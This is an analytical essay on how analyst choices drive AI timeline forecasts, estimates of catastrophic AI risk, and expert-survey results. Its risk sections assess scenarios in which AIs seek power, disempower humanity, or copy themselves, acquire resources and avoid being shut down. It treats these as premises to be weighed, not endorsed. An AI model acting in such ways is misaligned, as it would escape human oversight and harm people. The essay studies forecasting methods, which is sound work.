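Setting b to 1 gives Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula that starts with even odds. Davidson considered even odds far too high for a new field attempting something so ambitious, and examined lower odds. The table below uses invented inputs to show how much the starting odds affect the chance of AGI by 2050, given that it had not arrived by 2020.

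| Chance of success on the first trial | Trials begin in 1956 | Trials begin in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 32% | 59% |
| 1 in 300 | 8% | 9% |

The starting year matters a great deal if the analyst initially assumes even odds of success, but hardly at all if the assumed odds are long, because a sceptic learns little from another 44 failures. The analyst also chooses how to count trials, and could use months or years of researchers' work instead of calendar years.

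Epoch AI compared the two kinds of model in a literature review of forecasts made up to early 2023. Biological anchors gave an 8% chance of the milestone by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, while semi-informative priors gave 6%, 11% and 20%. The estimates nearly agree for the first decade but diverge afterwards because the biological anchors model is based on the assumption that enough computation will suffice, while a base-rate estimate includes the possibility that the problem needs several unforeseen breakthroughs and takes centuries. Two other base-rate models in the review also had medians after 2100, and a model of when scientists could emulate a whole brain had a median of 2064.

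Epoch AI's staff disagreed about how much to trust each kind of model. One person gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and semi-informative priors 0.08, while another gave them weights of 0.42 and 0.50. Applied to the five models in the review, the first person's weights give a 41% chance by 2050 and the second's give 26%.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that AI did improve mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. But that doesn't show that Davidson's base rates were wrong, because they deliberately leave out evidence about how AI is progressing. A forecaster is meant to start from them and then update. So 2052 and "after 2100" aren't rival forecasts, since only the 2052 estimate uses that evidence.

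### Putting a tournament's forecasts into Cotra's model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions over several months. Three of the questions resembled inputs in Cotra's model: the price of computation, spending on the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of algorithms. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) replaced Cotra's values for these inputs with the superforecasters' medians and kept the rest of the model unchanged.

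| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 0.7 × 10^18 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

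With the superforecasters' medians as inputs, the chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the new median as about 2080, but the model's probabilities of 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100 fit 2090 better. Using the low and high ends of the superforecasters' range instead of their medians gave probabilities from 7% to 32% by 2050.

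Growth in spending moved the result most, followed by the price of computation. Extended to 2050, Cotra's growth rates imply a training run of about $1 trillion, while the superforecasters' imply one of $300 million, a difference of more than 3,000 times. Their figures for operations per dollar differ by about 70 times by then. The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress moved the date in the other direction but offset only part of the effect of these differences.

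The swap is as close to a controlled experiment as this literature gets, since the equations and the required computation stayed fixed. It still doesn't isolate differences of judgement, because some inputs were defined differently. Tournament forecasters estimated the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the two- or threefold discounts that big companies get. The tournament's question about algorithms covered one image-recognition benchmark, while Cotra wanted the rate of progress for transformative AI in general. Some forecasters also relied on old price data and mistakenly predicted future prices above those already on offer. By the time Hadshar wrote, Epoch AI's estimates of actual spending already exceeded the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024.

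### The same forecasts in the Direct Approach

Hadshar repeated the exercise with the Direct Approach, whose median was then 2036. The superforecasters' inputs moved the median to 2065, and the experts' inputs moved it to 2052. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 70% to 38% with the superforecasters' inputs and to 49% with the experts'. Growth in spending again had the largest influence, followed closely by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters put spending growth at 6 to 11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's 34 to 91%.

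This time, the forecast of algorithmic progress delayed the date. The superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra but slower progress than Epoch AI, so the same answers about one benchmark moved the date earlier in Cotra's model and later in Epoch AI's. The effect of swapping an input depends as much on the number being replaced as on the model.

Epoch AI then changed the inputs itself. In October 2023, it raised its estimate of growth in spending by following the trend for all the significant training runs in its dataset instead of only the very largest. It also raised its estimate of algorithmic progress. The median is now 2029, seven years earlier than in the version Hadshar used. A bug fix between the two versions removed some simulations with absurdly low requirements, which should, if anything, have made the median later. Which training runs to include is an analyst choice,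 and the same team chose differently within a few months.

### The forecasters' own answers

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, which they defined as a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy. The superforecasters' median was 3.75%. With the superforecasters' own inputs, Cotra's model gave 35% and the Direct Approach gave 53%.

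Epoch AI's default inputs gave 76% for the same year. Swapping the inputs therefore accounts for 23 of the 72 percentage points between Epoch AI's model and the superforecasters, and the other 49 come from something other than the inputs. The superforecasters may have doubted the model's figure for the required computation, or doubted that computation was enough. Part of the remainder comes from differing definitions, since an AI could transform the world in Epoch AI's sense without economic growth passing 15%. On another tournament question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, the superforecasters' median was 20.5%, almost the same as the output of Cotra's model with their inputs. The model can therefore seem to misrepresent the superforecasters badly or hardly at all, depending on which direct question is used for the comparison.

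### Davidson's model with newer data

A later swap used measurements instead of other people's forecasts. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's full takeoff model, whose default settings put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Crox replaced the original growth rate of effective compute, about 2.5-fold a year, with the roughly 12-fold rate that Epoch AI had measured. Crox also judged that the AIs of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1 to 10%. The model assumes that going from 1% automation to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so this second change lowered the requirement for full automation about 5,000-fold, from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32.

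| | Original growth rates | Newer growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original requirement | About 2040 | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 | Late 2028 |

The new growth rates bring the date forward by about five years if they are changed before the requirement, and by about three if they are changed after it. Averaged over both orders, they account for roughly four of the eleven years and the lower requirement for seven. The order matters because a 5,000-fold cut in the requirement saves less time when effective compute is growing quickly.

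By this calculation, new data explains a little over a third of the shift and a judgement about current AIs explains the rest. But the two overlap. Crox had some evidence for the 2.5%, including METR's tests of AIs on research tasks, and also had to choose which parameters to adjust to match the growth rates. To make software efficiency triple each year, Crox had research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year and left the returns to research at 1.25, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Raising the returns instead would have matched the same data, but would also have strengthened the feedback from AI to research and probably brought the date closer.

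Crox then sketched three scenarios by hand, with different assumptions about current automation, the progress still needed and how soon growth would slow. The scenarios reach full automation at the end of 2026, in 2028 and in about 2036. All three start from the same recent measurements, so nearly all of that ten-year range comes from the assumptions.

### What a swap can't reveal

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies algorithmic progress as the input that Cotra got most wrong. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's figure is 200%, which means that the computation needed for a given task halves in less than eight months. Cotra's main source had found a halving time of 16 months for an image-recognition task, but Cotra lengthened this to between 2 and 3.5 years, reasoning that progress towards transformative AI would be harder than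 progress on a narrow benchmark. Cotra had warned that this was the least researched part of the model and that some readers would rather adjust the figure the other way. According to the retrospective, correcting this one number would have brought the forecast very close to present views.

But algorithmic progress was not among the inputs that drove the difference in the tournament swap. Cotra's and the superforecasters' estimates of it were both far too low, so swapping them changed little. A swap ranks inputs by how much two parties disagree about them, so an input that both get wrong in the same direction will look unimportant.

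Swapping inputs also can't show the effect of an input for which nobody has a second set of numbers. The tournament had no question about how much computation transformative AI requires, although Hadshar notes that Cotra's model is very sensitive to this requirement, and that if it is low enough, even the superforecasters' inputs allow very short timelines. According to the retrospective, the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the most plausible one is near the average of them all. That holds for dropping anchors from Cotra's list, but shifting the whole requirement, as Crox did, changes the date by years.

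These models are also not independent of one another. Cotra and Davidson both worked for Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI built the Direct Approach, GATE and the interactive version of Davidson's takeoff model, and describes the Direct Approach as most similar to Cotra's work. According to Epoch AI's documentation, GATE takes its default training requirement, 10^36.5 operations, from Cotra and its returns to chip research from Davidson, and these parameters are among those that affect its results most. If Cotra's requirement is a thousand times too high, the takeoff model and GATE will both be too slow, so their agreement with biological anchors is not evidence that biological anchors is right.

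Four of the five models also make progress depend on effective compute reaching a threshold, as do the AI Futures Model and, in a smoother form, Kwa's. Someone who rejects that assumption can't express the disagreement by changing an input, and even someone who broadly accepts it may not be able to make a model reflect their views. Greenblatt reviewed GATE for Epoch AI in *Comments from Ryan* after spending about three hours with it, and reported that its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median. Greenblatt tried other settings and suspected that none would close the gap, because GATE in effect ignores AIs that become faster or better than people at research.

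## Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI

Timeline models forecast when AI will reach some level of ability. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, an analyst also has to judge whether such AIs would seek power, whether people would deploy them anyway, and whether anyone could stop them. Because there are no past measurements to extrapolate, analysts often split the path to catastrophe into stages, estimate the probability of each stage given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities.

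### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021) gives the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy. The estimate concerns AIs that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises |
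|---|---|
| Timelines: building such AIs becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty: AIs that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed AIs seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
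| Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

The estimate is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities changed.

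Modest differences in the probability of each step compound quickly in a chain this long. Someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance gets an overall probability of 26%, while someone who gives each step 50% gets 1.6%, about 17 times lower.

A single analyst's estimates can also vary widely. When Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end values for every premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind, although he was using the same model and evidence.

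### Which premises carry the disagreement

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report, and Carlsmith's post *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* summarises the probabilities of twelve of them. Their totals run from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nine gave a number for every premise, which is enough to divide their disagreement among the premises. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so if P is a reviewer's total and p₁ to p₆ are the six probabilities,

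log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₆

share of premise i = Cov(log pᵢ, log P) / Var(log P)

The covariance in the second line is the premise's own variance plus its covariances with the other five premises. The six shares add up to 100%. The table gives these shares for the nine reviewers' products, first with all nine and then without the lowest.

| Premise | Range among the nine | Share, all nine | Share, without the lowest |
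|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25 to 90% | 1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 20 to 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1 to 80% | 48% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 10 to 90% | 6% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5 to 95% | 36% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 50 to 98% | 0% | 11% |

The shares of disagreement for all nine reviewers mostly reflect one reviewer, who put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. Leaving that reviewer out reduces the variance by 85%. Among the other eight, alignment difficulty and disempowerment are still the two largest sources of disagreement, but together they account for only half of it, and timelines are a close third.

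The reviewer with the lowest estimate has this much influence because the scale is logarithmic. On that scale, the gap between 0.00002% and the next estimate, 0.4%, is twice as large as the gap between 0.4% and the highest estimate, 44%. On an ordinary probability scale, the two highest estimates account for about three quarters of the squared distances from the mean, and the lowest accounts for 7%. A logarithmic scale is suited to studying why estimates differ by orders of magnitude. But a difference between two very small probabilities may not matter to a policymaker, who would learn more from asking why two reviewers were above 25%.

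About half of the variance among the eight estimates comes from covariances, because reviewers who found one premise unlikely tended to doubt others too. The typical estimate is a factor of 5 away from the geometric average, and would be a factor of 3 away if each reviewer's answers were unrelated to one another. The closest link is between timelines and disempowerment, whose logarithms have a correlation of 0.93. People who expect fast progress may also expect less time to respond when things go wrong, which could partly explain the link. But adding a single reviewer, Wallace, cuts the correlation to 0.38. Wallace did not give a full set of answers, but gave 10% for timelines and 75% for disempowerment.

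Disagreement about timelines has probably shrunk since these reviews. If all eight reviewers had treated the first premise as certain and changed nothing else, the variance would have been about a third lower. Most of the disagreement would therefore have remained even if they had fully agreed on when AI will become capable enough.

### Superforecasters on the same premises

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters to estimate the probability of each premise. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives their median estimates, in the order of the table, as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%.

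These superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. Multiplying their medians gives 0.2%, about 25 times lower than Carlsmith's 5%. Their estimates were lower by a factor of 8 for disempowerment, 2.6 for high-impact failures and 2.4 for the final premise, while their higher estimates for the first three premises together narrow the gap by a factor of 2.

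Carlsmith considers the last premise substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, since it concerns how bad an AI takeover would be. It accounts for about a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale. This part of the gap is a definitional choice, because two people who agree completely about what AIs will do could still report risks that differ by a factor of 2.4 if they disagree about what counts as a catastrophe.

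### The objection to long chains

Some critics argue that chains like this one bias the answer downwards, a problem the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) discusses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win.

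One event can't show that a method is biased, but there are more general reasons why multiplying the probabilities of several premises may underestimate the risk. People may not fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. They may also avoid probabilities near 100%, so that every extra premise lowers the estimate. And the catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false.

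An invented example shows how much the first of these mistakes can matter. Suppose an analyst thinks the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world each of six steps has a 90% chance, and in a careful one each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁶, or about 5%. The right answer is much higher:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 27%

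A 60% chance is a good estimate for each step taken alone. But if the first step happens, people are probably being careless, so the second has a 75% chance. If the first five happen, the sixth has a 90% chance. An analyst who used 60% for every step would underestimate the chance of all six happening by a factor of more than five.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, using a version of the argument with only three premises. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and he thought even that was too low, partly because of this fallacy. The number of stages can't explain most of the gap, because both used the same three premises. Soares expects a single AI to be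 able to overpower humanity quite suddenly, and expects people to respond incompetently to any warnings.

The reply to the objection is that multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid, so any bias has to come from the numbers people put in. Carlsmith adds that merging the premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. Some events do need many conditions. The three-premise version also gives about 5%, but that is a weak check because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two sets of probabilities consistent.

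Several forecasters have estimated the risk both directly and by multiplying the probabilities they gave to each premise of an argument, and their direct estimates tend to be higher. Ben Garfinkel's probabilities multiplied to 0.4%, but Garfinkel would have guessed a couple of percent and thought the structure might have biased the result somewhat downward. Daniel Kokotajlo's multiplied to 44%, compared with a stated overall estimate of 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiplied to 0.2%, compared with 1% for the argument as a whole.

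The last comparison is the least informative, because the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the products. For the nine reviewers, the product of the medians is 9.6% and the median of the products is 3.5%, so the discrepancy runs in the opposite direction. The comparisons for Garfinkel and Kokotajlo avoid this problem, since each compares one person's answers with their own overall view. They suggest that chaining can change a person's answer by a factor of about 1.5 to 5, but they can't show that the chained answer is the mistaken one.

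According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forecaster can make an event look too likely by listing many ways for it to happen. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give about a 65% chance that at least one happens. If the forecaster slightly overestimates each route, or treats overlapping routes as independent, the combined estimate will be too high.

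### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the ways in which humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If very powerful AIs do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and switch off the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four defences to fail, so the model is another chain:

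P(doom) = product of the four probabilities of failure, each given that the earlier defences failed

Giving each of the four defences a 50% chance of failing makes the total risk 6.25%, four times the 1.56% produced by six steps at 50% each. The two figures differ only because the number of stages differs, so for someone with no firm view on any stage, the estimate depends on how the modeller divided up the scenario.

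Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no reason to favour either outcome should arrive at a higher probability of doom than one might first think, because of how the layers of defence relate to one another. The estimate depends on which possibilities are treated as equally likely. Treating success and failure as equally likely at each of the four layers gives 6.25%. The model also has five possible endings, one for each defence that might work and one for doom, and treating those as equally likely gives 20%. Treating doom and survival as equally likely gives 50%. Ignorance alone is no reason to prefer one of these, so even an analyst who starts from a neutral position has to choose how to divide up the possibilities. Grossi also separates risk from uncertainty, and uses the model to illustrate the philosophical limits of "linear" models of risk.

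### Distributions in place of single numbers

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates 2022) kept the chain but replaced each point estimate with a distribution. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation. Its best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and it concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Bates argues that means are misleading when uncertainty about conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude.

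A small example shows why the mean and the median separate. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 20% or 80%, and an analyst thinks the two values equally likely and independent across steps. There are 64 combinations. The median combination has three low values and three high ones:

0.2³ × 0.8³ = 0.4%

The mean is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, about four times the median. Most of the possible worlds are fairly safe, but two thirds of the mean comes from the seven most dangerous combinations, those in which at most one step has the low value.

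But replacing single numbers with distributions leaves the probability of catastrophe in this example at 1.6%, the same as if the analyst had written 50% for every step. If nobody knows which of the 64 combinations is the real one, the chance of catastrophe is the average over all of them. The median describes how dangerous the typical combination is.

Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* uses geometric averaging, which pulls its estimate down. A commenter on the forum version asked what interpretation could justify a geometric average over possible worlds. Another replied that the geometric mean of odds is a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, though others dispute this. The choice of average therefore depends on whether the distribution represents one analyst's uncertainty about the world or the forecasts of a crowd. The ordinary mean gives a single analyst's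 probability, but combining a crowd's forecasts requires the analyst to choose a pooling rule.

Other critics objected that Bates had varied the model's numbers but not its structure, and that other structures might well raise the risk. But in a later essay on the same kind of model, allowing dangerous AI and the solution to alignment to arrive in either order reduced the risk by around a third, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious.

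### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether long discussion would reduce the disagreement, as it should if the disagreement came mainly from haste or from misunderstanding the other side's case. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in the field who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

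The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

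Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The first was that participants hadn't engaged or hadn't understood each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, since both groups could summarise the other's arguments well.

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen before 2030. To test it, participants proposed questions that would resolve by then and estimated the risk given each possible answer. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In expectation, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress would narrow it less. One answer might still more than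 triple a sceptic's estimate, from 1% to 3.4%.

The study found more support for the third explanation, that the groups had different long-term expectations. They gave similar odds of powerful AI by 2100, which the study defined as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

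The groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or very low human well-being caused by AI. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, a difference of a factor of 1.3, compared with about 170 for the final medians on extinction or collapse by 2100. The groups still disagreed about the risk this century, and a catastrophe this century is a different prospect from one in the year 2800. But the same 22 people can appear to nearly agree or to disagree sharply, depending on the choice of outcome and deadline. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* similarly thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

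The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. The study doesn't estimate how much of the gap this explains, but the explanation is consistent with the disagreement that remained after the discussions.

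This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars in other adversarial collaborations. When asked whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

### Are prior beliefs analyst choices?

A prior is the probability that someone assigns before considering a given body of evidence. Bayes' rule shows how it affects the final estimate:

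odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

At the end of the collaboration, the median sceptic's 0.12% corresponded to odds of 1 to 832 and the median concerned participant's 20% to odds of 1 to 4, a difference of a factor of 208. The likelihood ratio of new evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. If both sides assign the evidence the same ratio, it multiplies both odds equally and the factor stays at 208. The gap in percentage points can still grow. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would take the sceptic to 1.2% and the concerned participant to 71%.

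*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that rules out disagreement like this under strict conditions. If rational people start with identical priors, and all know each other's current probabilities and know that everyone knows them, their probabilities must be equal. The participants in the collaboration knew each other's views well, so they probably had different priors or fell short of the theorem's standard of rationality. Real people do both, and critics of the theorem most often question its assumption of identical priors.

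A prior seems to count as an analyst choice, since competent people hold both groups' priors and neither prior is a mistake. Analysts can also write priors down and vary them, as Davidson did in the semi-informative priors model.

On the other hand, people don't choose their beliefs the way they choose control variables. An economist who prefers one set of controls can run the model with another and sincerely report both results, but a sceptic who tries out the concerned group's prior is calculating somebody else's estimate. Where evidence is thin, the prior determines most of the estimate. Counting it as an analyst choice would make almost any disagreement a matter of analyst choice, and the term would no longer distinguish one source of disagreement from another.

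Analysts can compare advanced AI with past technologies or with the arrival of a more intelligent species. This is a structural choice, which they can state, defend and change. If they disagree about how plausible each comparison is, that is closer to an ordinary disagreement about the world. The two are hard to separate in practice, because people may pick the comparison that suits a conclusion they already find plausible.

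Forecasters' track records don't yet show whose priors deserve more trust, though they might eventually. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts had performed about equally well overall. Accuracy on short-term questions may also be weak evidence of how well someone can forecast events in 2100.

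Some critics see this as a reason to keep such numbers out of policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The argument applies most clearly to severe restrictions, such as a ban on openly releasing AI models. But the sceptics' 0.12% depends on a contestable prior as much as the concerned group's 20% does, so a government that used the low number to justify doing nothing would also be basing its policy on a controversial belief.

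## Question wording and pooling in expert surveys

Participants in the adversarial collaboration had eight weeks to work out what each question meant, but most people who answer surveys about AI see a question once. The organisers' analyst choices include the outcome, the wording, the form of the answer and, later, the rule for combining answers. Surveys can measure the effects of some of these choices more cleanly than timeline models can, because organisers can randomly assign people different versions of a question.

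### Two milestones, 69 years apart

The best example is the survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues took part, about 15% of those contacted. AI has changed so much since then that its forecast dates are mainly of historical interest, but the survey's design is still useful.

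Software randomly assigned each respondent a subset of the questions, so the groups that saw different versions of a question should have had the same beliefs on average. If their answers differ by more than sampling error, something about the version must have caused the difference. Comparing two organisations' surveys can't isolate this effect, because the respondents differ as well as the questions.

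Two differently worded questions in the survey produced medians of 2047 for when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for when the same would be true of every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

The need for economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues mention, shouldn't affect the answers, because both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have misread the question and allowed for deployment anyway, or may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Part of the spread may come from how people read the words, as with the vague question in the football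 experiment.

The two versions also differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Comparing the randomly assigned groups therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences, and can't isolate the effect of the two words.

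The gap was also over 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which covers the first of the three surveys, reports that the 2016 respondents gave full automation of labour a 50% chance of happening within 122 years.

### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also split respondents at random between two response formats. Half gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years, or 40 instead of 50 for the task question. Adamczewski lists the median answers before any curve fitting:

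| What respondents had to supply | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, respondents who were asked for a year gave a median of 20 years until a 50% chance. Among those asked for a probability, the median didn't reach 50% until 40 years. The combined forecasts also differ by a factor of two, at 17 and 34 years respectively. That gap is larger than the 13 years by which the survey's headline date for tasks moved between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted both equally, and the published date of 2047 lies between the two.

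People who saw the same version of the question still disagreed widely. Among those asked for a year, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance ranged from 7 to 50 years for tasks and from 20 to 200 years for occupations. We can use these ranges to roughly estimate each factor's share of the variance in the logarithm of the wait, if we assume that answers follow a bell curve on that scale, that the response format doubles the wait for both milestones, and that each version gets equal weight. Differences between people then account for about two thirds of the variance, the milestone's wording for a quarter and the response format for less than a tenth.

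### Four questions about extinction

The survey also included three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each respondent saw at most one. In a separate question, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, on the assumption that machines will one day outperform people at every task.

| Outcome | Mean | Median | Respondents giving at least 10% |
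|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example | 9.0% | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third outcome can't be more probable than the first. Yet respondents gave it a higher mean and twice the median. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The mean rose by only a fifth, however, and the doubling of the median exaggerates the effect. Many people answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%.

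The 100-year deadline made little difference. The gap between the first two means is 1.7 standard errors, which could be due to chance. Respondents may have thought that most of the risk falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

The last row shows a larger effect. An extremely bad outcome seems to be a broader category than extinction or disempowerment, but its mean was little more than half that of the first row, most likely because respondents also had to assign some probability to four other outcomes. Still, all the medians are between 5% and 10%, so they differ by at most a factor of two, while the estimates of the two sides in the adversarial collaboration differ by a factor of about 170.

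### Percentages and odds

The response format can matter far more for events that people consider very unlikely. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for their estimate in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million.

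2% ÷ (1 / 30,000,000) = 600,000

For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues call this an extreme example of how wording can affect answers.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. Either version could bias the answers. People asked for a percentage may start from whole numbers between 1 and 99, and even 1% is a substantial risk of extinction. People who have just read about lightning deaths may start from numbers that are far too low.

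It is also unclear how much of the effect would carry over to experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, so thinking about very unlikely events doesn't seem to lower people's estimates. This is weak evidence, because people who already consider the risk high have more reason to think about it.

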